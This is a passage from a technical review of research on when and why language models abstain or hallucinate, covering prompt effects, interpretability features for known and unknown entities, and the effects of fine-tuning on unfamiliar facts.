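Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told models to reply "I don't know" when there was too little evidence and to question false assumptions. On this benchmark, the prompt raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary assistants, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. The models could therefore recognise more of the questions that called for abstention than their usual replies showed, although the researchers doubt that a prompt would fix poor reasoning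 about uncertainty.

### Offering "Unknown" as an answer

A model can also abstain when it should answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this with logic problems that give some facts and ask whether a hypothesis is true or false. The current version, revised in October 2026, tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 1,000 problems that all have a definite answer.

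When the models had to choose between true and false, they got 79% right on average. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", they chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell to about 60%. GPT-5.4-nano declined to answer 69% of the problems in one of the two datasets. Adding the same option to four multiple-choice tests lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option itself triggers much of this abstention. When they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often, with a difference of at most 6.2 points. But the instruction above the options still listed three possible verdicts on the hypothesis, "true, false, or undetermined", and the random word was the only option left for the third. The models apparently used the word to mean "undetermined", and one wrote that it would use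 "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". A cleaner test would add the word to a prompt that mentions only true and false.

The researchers also went back to the problems that the models had declined and removed the option. This time the models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that they had declined problems they could solve. With two options, though, a model that guesses gets half right. If it knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

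$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

An accuracy of 66% then gives α = 32%, so the researchers estimate that the model could solve about a third of the problems it abstained on. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on the harder dataset was 52.5%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

Even the 32% may be too high, because removing "Unknown" reveals that the hypothesis must be either true or false. Suppose that half of 100 hypotheses are true and half false, and that a model can prove 40 of the 50 true ones and disprove 25 of the 50 false ones. If it can answer "Unknown", it gets 65 right and declines 35. If it must choose, it can answer "false" whenever it finds no proof, which gets 90 right, including 25 of the 35 it had declined (71%). These figures resemble the real ones, yet the model had no proof or disproof for any problem it declined. The follow-up prompt also gave the models a second attempt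 and a hint, since it told them to pay more attention and that the problem could be "reasoned out".

The abstentions were also more selective than the word "artifact" implies, though too frequent by most ordinary standards. With the option available, the models were right on about 91% of the problems they answered, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. Wrong answers fell from about 21 per 100 problems to 6, and right answers from 79 to 60. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, abstaining this often improves the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 points. The models chose "Unknown" far more often, 85% of the time, on a separate set of problems where the facts didn't settle the answer.

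Ling and colleagues also claim that the models reach the right answer in their written reasoning and then override it. But a second program that read the reasoning found the right answer in 40.6% of the declined cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%, which the researchers accept is no better than chance. Such cases can be hard to judge. In one of their examples, the premises are that Jack is an employee or a wage earner, and that he is "either a human or a phone". The hypothesis is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that Jack could be a human and not a phone, and answered "Uncertain". The researchers count this reasoning as a correct refutation, but it shows only that the hypothesis needn't be true, so "Uncertain" follows from it. To reach "false", the model also had to use the fact that all employees and wage earners are human, and to read "either ... or" as meaning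 that Jack can't be both.

The results for the three commercial models also call for caution. The researchers accessed these models through a partner company's own deployment and note that performance differed greatly from that of the public versions, for reasons they are still investigating.

### Is instruction tuning the cause?

Ling and colleagues attribute the extra abstention to instruction tuning. To support this, they compared three versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B: the base model, the version after SFT, and RL-Zero, which is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They used the logit lens, which converts a network's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next word, to measure how much offering "UNKNOWN" as an answer raised its odds against the other two answers. At the final layer, the odds rose by a factor of about 120,000 after SFT,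 about 220 in the base model and about 2 in RL-Zero.

This is a large difference in how the models react to the option, but it doesn't show which model would choose it more often. Suppose one model gives "UNKNOWN" odds of 1 to 120,000 when the prompt doesn't offer it, and another gives it odds of 1 to 220. If offering the word brings both to even odds, they will choose it equally often, although the first has changed far more. Instruction tuning teaches models to choose from the answers offered, so a tuned model could easily have much lower odds when "UNKNOWN" isn't one of them. The tuned versions also received the question in a chat template, while the base model received it as plain text. The assistant text in Olmo's midtraining data complicates the comparison further.

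Ling and colleagues directly measured how often the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 abstain, at four sizes up to 31 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and unnecessary abstention. On the harder dataset, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra abstention. As model size increased, the tuned versions abstained less and the base versions abstained more, and the gap had largely closed at the two largest sizes.

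The researchers interpret this as larger models reducing a problem that instruction tuning creates. That fits the tuned models, because abstention rose with the number of steps a problem needed, so a stronger tuned model that solves more problems should decline fewer. But instruction tuning can't explain why base models abstain more as they grow. A better explanation may be that a model must understand the instruction offering a third answer before it can choose that answer. Large base models can learn to do this from pretraining, while small ones need instruction tuning. Tuning would then bring out a behaviour that pretraining can also produce, at least when the prompt includes the option. Google's training data are private, so part of the large base models' ability could come from instruction data in their pretraining.

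Ling and colleagues offer a plausible reason why tuned models might abstain on the wrong questions. In some training examples, the model answers "Unknown" because the question has no answer, and in others because the question is too hard. The two kinds of example look the same, so the model may learn to answer "Unknown" whenever a problem gets difficult. Ling and colleagues haven't tested this explanation by changing the training data.

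### Naming the reply

Factual questions are closer to the award example than logic problems, which test whether the answer follows from the text. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tested 12 checkpoints on 1,000 factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. The checkpoints were taken after SFT, after preference training and at release from four open recipes: Olmo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. When they had to answer every question, they got between 35% and 61% right.

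The prompts included a confidence threshold, following Kalai and colleagues' open rubric. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Abstention rose to 91%. In prompts without the threshold rule, the same line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase abstention. With the added line, abstention fell by 0.8 points, though it had little room to rise because the models were already declining 93% of the questions. Without the line, there was plenty of room, but abstention fell by 5.5 points. The final Olmo 3 declined 40% of the questions at one threshold and then answered them at a higher one, which is inconsistent if its confidence in the answers stayed the same.

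Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Telling the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, led to a rate of 55%. Asking for a reply of a few words lowered abstention to 9%, so the "I abstain" line probably worked because it specified what to reply, not because it asked for a short reply.

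A model's failure to follow the threshold could come from a poor estimate of its chance of being right or a poor policy for when to abstain. To separate them, Moon showed each model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that it was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. The models barely used the threshold even when they didn't need to estimate anything. Some gave considerable weight to their own opinion of the answer as well as the stated probability, so the test doesn't measure policy alone.

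The estimate was fairly good. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, but their best guesses on those questions were right about 85% of the time, compared with 47% overall. Choosing the same number of questions by highest P(True) was not clearly better. The models picked questions they were likely to get right, but their threshold for answering was much too high. The final Olmo 3 put 483 of 500 questions below a 50% threshold, although it would have got about 155 of them right.

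Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, by rescaling P(True) to match accuracy and accepting only answers that then scored above 50%. The models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With one point off for each error, they scored about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with 5 with the "I abstain" line. The rescaling used the correct answers to the test questions, which inflated the score. When the rescaling was based on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the advantage disappeared, and at a threshold of 75% the method did worse than the "I abstain" line.

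These models were small, but eight others with up to 32 billion parameters also changed little when the threshold rose, by between −0.6 and +4.8 points with the added line. The much stronger assistants that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold.

### Four recipes, stage by stage

The table shows how each recipe's results changed from SFT to preference training to release. The abstention rates are for the 75% threshold without the "I abstain" line. The AUROC figures measure how well P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones.

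| Recipe | Abstention (%), by stage | AUROC of P(True), by stage |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 48 → 70 → 70 | 0.74 → 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 → 6 → 5 | 0.70 → 0.74 → 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3 → 3 → 5 | 0.70 → 0.68 → 0.66 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7 → 12 → 10 | 0.82 → 0.80 → 0.83 |

Olmo 3 abstained far more than the others at every stage, but its P(True) was no better than SmolLM3's. Preference training raised its abstention by 22 points but barely changed the AUROC. In all four recipes, preference training sharpened the probabilities on multiple-choice questions but had little effect on how well they ranked the answers. The results fit the intermediate view, but they don't show where the estimate came from, since every checkpoint in the table had been through SFT.

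RLVR didn't consistently reduce abstention here, unlike on AbstentionBench. SmolLM3's last step merged checkpoints instead of using RLVR. Both studies tested the Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, and the final version abstained on half of AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions but on only 2% of Moon's factual questions when the prompt stated no rule. Although the two studies define abstention differently, the difference is still what one would expect from a model that had learned to spot faulty questions but not to admit gaps in its own knowledge.

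Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have nearly the same post-training on different base models, so comparing them is a rough test of what the base model contributes. Both abstained on 5% of questions under the rule, but with the "I abstain" line and no rule, OLMo 2 abstained on 81% and Tülu 3 on 23%. Either the base models or small differences in the recipes had a large effect that didn't appear with the first prompt. The four recipes also aren't independent tests of preference training, because three of them use preference data that largely derives from Tülu 3's.

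Olmo 3's final version explicitly abstained in its first sentence 62% of the time under the rule, compared with 0.2% for Tülu 3. In the other three families, most replies that the grader counted as abstentions gave no answer but didn't say that the model didn't know it.

Moon's small comparison of reasoning models is consistent with AbstentionBench. On 100 questions at the 75% threshold, Olmo 3 Think abstained on 35% and the ordinary Olmo 3 assistant on 69%. About half of Think's abstentions were replies that ran out of space before it finished reasoning, so it declined to answer even fewer questions than the 35% suggests.

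Unfinished replies caused a more serious problem at SmolLM3's midtraining checkpoint, the only one in the study from just before SFT. At a 75% threshold, 99% of its replies hit the 256-token limit, and the grader counted most of these as abstentions. The checkpoint scored better at this threshold than any of the 12 post-trained ones, but its score is not good evidence that it abstained well. Its recorded abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, from 72% at 50% to 73% at 90%. After SFT, the rate at the 50% threshold fell to 10%. Moon concludes that SFT had mainly taught the model the format of a reply, rather than taught it to bluff.

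A fair test would need example answers in the prompt so that such a model replies briefly and stops, but the examples can also make it more or less likely to abstain.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon tried to teach the released Olmo 3 assistant to follow a stated threshold, using about 2,300 TriviaQA questions. For each question, the training examples included thresholds of 50% and 90%. The right response was the model's own answer if its rescaled P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

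The model learned to abstain, but it didn't learn a rule for when to do so. At the two thresholds it had trained on, 50% and 90%, it answered 31% of the test questions and none of them, respectively. At a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more, it answered only 17%. Its accuracy when told never to abstain didn't fall, so it still had the knowledge. In a later run with four training thresholds, it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at values it hadn't trained on. It also scored higher than it would have by always abstaining at the new thresholds of 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. This version had 50% more training examples, so the improvement may not come only from the wider range of thresholds.

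The model's learned abstention depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, the first version answered 1% of the questions and the later version about 5%. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered about 93%.

The training may not have used Olmo 3's knowledge of itself. A copy trained with another model's confidence ratings chose which questions to answer about as well as the copy trained with Olmo 3's own ratings, so it had probably learned which questions are hard for models in general. In a single run with Qwen 2.5 7B, the model's own ratings worked better than another model's, and the trained model scored higher than always abstaining would at the 75% threshold, which was not used in training.

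## Evidence from inside the network

A model's replies alone can't show what made it abstain, so other researchers have examined the activity inside the network that precedes an abstention.

### Features and steering

For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the model has to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers.

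A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions, chosen from many thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here x is the residual stream, b is a constant, each d<sub>j</sub> is a direction and a<sub>j</sub> is how active it is. The SAE is trained to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all of the a<sub>j</sub> at zero. Each direction is a feature, which ideally is active only when the text has some recognisable property, such as mentioning a film.

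A feature can be active before most abstentions without causing any of them. For example, a feature that responds to odd spellings would often be active when someone asks about an invented person, even if another part of the network determined whether the model answered. Researchers can test for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream, replacing x with x + αd<sub>j</sub>, and checking whether the reply changes. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 along a confidence direction in this way. If the reply changes, later layers respond to that direction. But the added vector may be much larger than anything that occurs naturally, so the model may not normally rely on the feature.

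### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on what Gemma 2 could recall rather than on how famous the name is, although a lucky guess could put a name in the wrong group.

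The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the base model's activity. For each feature, the researchers measured how often it was active on the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference. They ranked features by their worst score across the four types of name, which favours features that distinguish known from unknown names in every type. They excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile.

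The best features were in the middle layers. One is active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another is active for a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, for "20 Angry Men" and for "Michael Joordan". Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, rechecked both on 800 names set aside for testing. The known-name feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874. The unknown-name feature had an AUROC of 0.745, so it is informative but makes many mistakes.

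Ferrando and colleagues then used these features from the base model to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they increased the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Che and Li tested 400 such questions and found that the model abstained on 33.0% without steering and 79.0% with it, using a steering strength at the low end of the original study's range. Steering also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player.

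The effect was weaker in the other direction. Increasing the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss, but the model abstained only slightly less often across the whole set.

To control for the size of the push, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction. The edited model declined far fewer questions, which is evidence that the chat model normally uses this direction. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

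The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and some carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. In Gemma 2, these heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. This suggests why pretraining might produce such features. A model predicts text better if it falls back on general frequencies for unfamiliar names, like the ideal guesser in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment. The unknown-name feature could help by keeping the model from searching for facts it doesn't have.

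Features from the base model changed a behaviour that Google had trained into the chat model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning "repurposed this existing mechanism". There is good evidence that the base model distinguishes known names from unknown ones, but that doesn't mean it would abstain. It had little chance to abstain in the experiment, because a sentence ending in "was directed by" is normally followed by a name. The suggestion also holds only if the chat model uses the feature, at the values it normally takes, to determine whether to answer.

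### Feature values that occur naturally

Ferrando and colleagues' steering vector was about twice the size of the whole residual stream. To test whether smaller changes matter, Che and Li set the unknown-name feature to different values at the last token of each name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting it to the value it reaches under the original steering, which is higher than any it took without steering, raised abstention by 12 points. The original method also steered every later token in the prompt, which presumably explains much of its larger effect.

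Che and Li then paired questions about known names with questions about unknown names and swapped the feature's values between them. Installation, in their terms, puts the value from the unknown name into the question about the known name, and removal does the reverse. If the feature carried all the information that the decision to abstain depends on, installation would make the model abstain as often on known names as on unknown ones.

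They did the same with a broader direction, the average difference between the residual streams for known and unknown names. The table gives each effect as a share of the natural difference in abstention between known and unknown names, which was 28 points in Gemma and 45 in Llama.

| What the researchers exchanged | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B chat | 12% | 7% |
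| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B chat | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference | Gemma 2 2B chat | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 89% | 7% |

Neither of the two single features had any effect clearly different from zero. The test can detect effects of natural size, since setting a direction for refusing harmful instructions to its usual value raised refusals by 29 points. The average difference had much larger effects. In Llama, installing it accounted for about 40 of the 45 points. A name's familiarity therefore seems to influence abstention in these assistants, but little of that influence passes through the two published features.

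Removing the direction from Llama had little effect, possibly because other tokens or later layers hold the same information. For the same reason, the removal results are weak evidence against the earlier weight-editing experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, whose edit acted everywhere. When Che and Li deleted the harmful-instruction direction at one layer and one token, refusals fell by 5 points, but when they deleted it everywhere, refusals fell by 45.

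Che and Li found their average directions in the assistants, not the base models, so their strongest result doesn't show that these directions came from pretraining.

Other attempts to control abstention with a single feature have had mixed results. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a similar feature in the much larger Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. According to Che and Li, steering with it didn't improve the model's calibration, and disabling several features together increased hallucination. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested a different feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active for 88% of invented names and no real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model declined to answer. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder did change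 how models respond to unknown names by steering along directions associated with making things up.

### A default of declining in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a fuller circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant the company released in October 2024. They built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then traced how the features active on a prompt strengthen or weaken each other and make the reply more or less likely. Because the replacement is only an approximation, they checked the main steps by changing features in Claude itself.

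When someone asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. Features that are active on nearly any chat prompt activate this group, so declining appears to be Claude's default. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, add to the effect. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude replies "Basketball". Anthropic called this default counter-intuitive in a summary of the research for a general audience.

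Most of the checks supported this account. Activating the known-answer features for Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' natural activity, so Che and Li's concern about Gemma applies here too. Lindsey and colleagues say they have probably found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

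Hallucination can occur when the suppression happens when it shouldn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

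Lindsey and colleagues make only limited claims about which stage of training produced what they found. They call hallucination a "natural" behaviour because pretraining rewards plausible guesses, and they write that fine-tuning mitigates it by training models not to guess when they act as the assistant.

In their example, Claude continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the text appeared outside the chat format. They describe Claude here as operating like a base model, but it had the finished assistant's weights. So even after post-training, Claude's tendency to decline depended on the chat format. Since that format is rare in ordinary web text, this is good evidence that post-training linked being asked a question in a chat to declining. It doesn't show when the known-entity features formed, because the researchers didn't trace the same circuit in an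 earlier checkpoint.

For harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers were mostly active on text like that used in pretraining, while more general features for harmful requests were mostly active in chats. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, though a dictionary trained on text without refusals would probably miss such features even if the model had them. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning connects concepts the model learned in pretraining and uses them to trigger a refusal. The "can't answer" features may have developed in the same way, but this evidence concerns harmful requests.

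### Familiar names and missing facts

The Karpathy example shows that recognising a name is different from recalling the requested fact. A model might recognise the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, and even recall who received it in some years, but not recall the 2010 winner. A feature that responds only to the award's name would have the same value whichever year the question was about, so it couldn't separate the questions the model should answer from those it should decline.

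Che and Li tested whether the known-name feature gives a model access to facts. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the entire residual stream from the common name to the alias raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the value of the known-name feature did not raise it.

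Even a test of recognition may partly measure spelling. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that a classifier could separate real names from fabricated ones with an AUROC of up to 0.786 using only the text of the name. It also cautions that a model may register that something exists but know no usable facts about it. Galeone and colleagues got a perfect score from a probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity), but their invented places had names like Norlandia, which the probe may have detected by spelling. They also found that an attention head separated obscure real names from common ones, so spelling probably isn't the whole explanation.

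Calibrated abstention requires a signal about the particular answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to produce one such signal, P(IK). Ferrando and colleagues found another in the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B, using only questions it had tried to answer. The activity of one feature before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. On web text, the same feature is most active in sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation".

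This is some of the more direct evidence linking what people write about missing information to a model's own errors. It suggests that text about undisclosed facts could have helped form a concept that the model then applies to gaps in its own knowledge. But the researchers found the feature in an assistant, so post-training may have created the link between the concept and the model's errors.

### Assistants that answer by default

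At least one assistant does not decline by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small assistant from Alibaba, 784 factual questions. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of 153 obscure questions about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

Nearly all the questions about later events mentioned a year, so a recent date seems to trigger most of this abstention. But the model gave wrong answers to another 246 of these questions, so the date isn't the only influence. A probe of the model's internal state predicted which of them it would decline about 10 points more accurately than the best method that used only the question.

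Kazei also searched an SAE trained on the Qwen base model and found features connected with the opening of a refusal, typically "As of my knowledge cutoff", but no comparable feature for making something up. This model appears to answer by default and to need a trigger to decline, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues describe in Claude. Llama 3.2 3B was much closer to Claude, declining 97.5% of the later questions that it didn't answer correctly.

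Kazei suggests that post-training determines the default. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 includes examples of declining questions that the model would otherwise get confidently wrong. However, Llama and Qwen also had different pretraining, so comparing them can't show which stage made the difference. The same problem affects Kazei's PopQA result, in which a probe's predictions of whether Llama would answer correctly were about 25 points more accurate than predictions from the question alone. The gain was about 4 points for the small Qwen model and 6 for one more than twice its size.

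Steering Qwen3 towards refusal mostly changed how its replies began. When the steering vector was slightly smaller than the residual stream, 97% of a sample of wrong answers now started with refusal words, but only 30% became actual refusals. In the others, the model started with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing it to start with the same words without steering produced refusals about equally often. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left nearly all correct answers unchanged, so the model hadn't been withholding many correct answers.

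The single SAE feature with the clearest effect on these openings mainly promotes the word "as". The SAE was trained on the base model, so this feature also came from pretraining. But any base model can write "as", so the feature is hardly evidence that pretraining produced a habit of admitting ignorance.

### Comparing base models with their assistants

In an earlier study, *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models a passage and a question that the passage didn't answer. Even when a model made up an answer, its internal state often indicated that the question was unanswerable. These models had already been instruction-tuned. The missing information was also missing from the passage rather than from the model's own knowledge, so the result is more about reading than about whether models can recognize what they don't know.

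A model's wording can also fail to match its uncertainty. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction inside the model that controls how uncertain a reply sounds. Its value correlated only moderately with the model's uncertainty, measured by how much its sampled answers differed in meaning. Adjusting the value to match that uncertainty reduced confident hallucinations by about 30%. This fits the view that assistants have a usable estimate of their uncertainty that their wording doesn't fully reflect, but it doesn't show at which stage of training either one arises.

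Galeone and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B before and after instruction tuning. They measured the cosine between a direction for detecting invented names and a direction for refusing, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The cosine was 0.12 in both versions. They conclude that pretraining had already separated detecting from refusing.

The measurement can't support that conclusion, because the researchers built both directions from the output vectors of chosen words, not from the model's activity on any question. The detection direction favours "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" over "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The refusal direction favours "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" over "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". "I" and "The" are on the same side in both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If the vectors for different words were unrelated and equally long,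 this overlap alone would give a cosine of

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

The 0.12 result may therefore reflect little more than the choice of words. It stayed the same after instruction tuning, which suggests only that the tuning barely changed those words' output vectors.

*How Post-training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a more useful comparison, between base models and their post-trained versions. The direction separating true statements from false ones was very similar in both, and the base model's direction could steer the post-trained model. The direction for refusing harmful requests differed between the two and transferred poorly from the base model. This roughly fits the intermediate view, in which the signal about truth is inherited from pretraining and post-training largely creates the policy. But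 judging whether a statement is true is a different task from recognising that one has no answer, and refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance.

Refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety share some of their mechanism. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, one makes a sensitive request about something real, and the other two are versions that a model can safely answer. The average change in internal activity from an answerable prompt to a refused one was similar for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most.

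A probe trained to detect safety refusals also classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety cases, where guessing would get 50%. The two kinds of refusal differed mainly in the upper layers. Ling and colleagues also found a late effect in Olmo 3, where offering "Unknown" as an answer raised its probability sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers.

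If post-training creates most of the direction for safety refusals, it probably also creates the part of that direction that knowledge refusals share. That part may be smaller than the results suggest. Many of the knowledge prompts were on sensitive subjects, such as finding the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and the researchers kept only sets in which all six of their models declined both kinds of prompt. The question about the 2010 award isn't sensitive, so a model might decline it in a different way.

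If post-training mainly connects a signal inherited from pretraining to a refusal, developers should be able to train that connection deliberately. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues propose doing this by training the effect of steering into a model's weights, instead of steering the model each time it runs.

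## Experiments with supervised examples

The simplest way to teach a model to admit ignorance is to put "I don't know" into its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. But whoever writes the examples usually can't tell what the model knows. John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT according to Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, discussed this problem in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023.

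### A mismatch in knowledge

According to The Decoder's report of the lecture, Schulman compared a base model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads from the graph. Suppose a training example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to look up what it has stored and output it. Suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the correct answer, *Solo*. If that title wasn't in the pretraining data, the example teaches the model to make up an answer when it has no fact to look up. Training on responses that contradict what the model has stored can also teach it to withhold information.

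In *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao described how behavior cloning, or training a model to copy demonstrations, can make the model's confidence a poor match for its knowledge. Suppose an expert looks up a birthday and then states it confidently. A model that copies the expert but can't see what the expert looked up will do best by stating a plausible date just as confidently. Conversely, a model that knows more than the demonstrator learns to act as though it knew less.

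Yoav Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in a note written the same month as the lecture. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know may just memorise that answer, which does little harm. But developers want the model to generalise from its examples, and if it generalises from this one, it learns to answer whether or not it knows. Training on another assistant's replies has the same flaw. The new model will make up answers when only the other assistant knew the facts, and may decline questions that it could answer but the other assistant couldn't. Olmo 3 Think is exposed to both problems because it trained on other models' responses.

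Goldberg concluded that supervised examples can't teach truthful answering and that reinforcement learning is necessary. This follows only if developers can't find out what the model knows, but they can estimate this by asking it the question many times before writing the example. The right answer to train on therefore depends on the model. If one model reliably names Sugeno as the 2010 award winner and another names someone different each time, the first should be trained to answer "Sugeno" and the second "I don't know".

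### Training on facts the model doesn't have

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and questions generated from Wikidata, such as "Where is Benedict located?" For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four worked examples, and recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 sampled answers to each prompt. They counted a question as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for about a third of the questions. The test seems to have worked well, because the model still got almost none of the unknown test questions right after fine-tuning.

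The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions with correct answers, and varied the share of unknown ones from none to all. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no measurable harm, since removing them made almost no difference. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

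$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. The accuracy of the model trained on such a set did fall, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes.

The damage extended to facts the model had known very well. Before fine-tuning, its most probable answer to some questions was correct with all ten prompts. After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, it got only 55.8% of these questions right, while a model trained for as long on well-known facts got 98.4% right.

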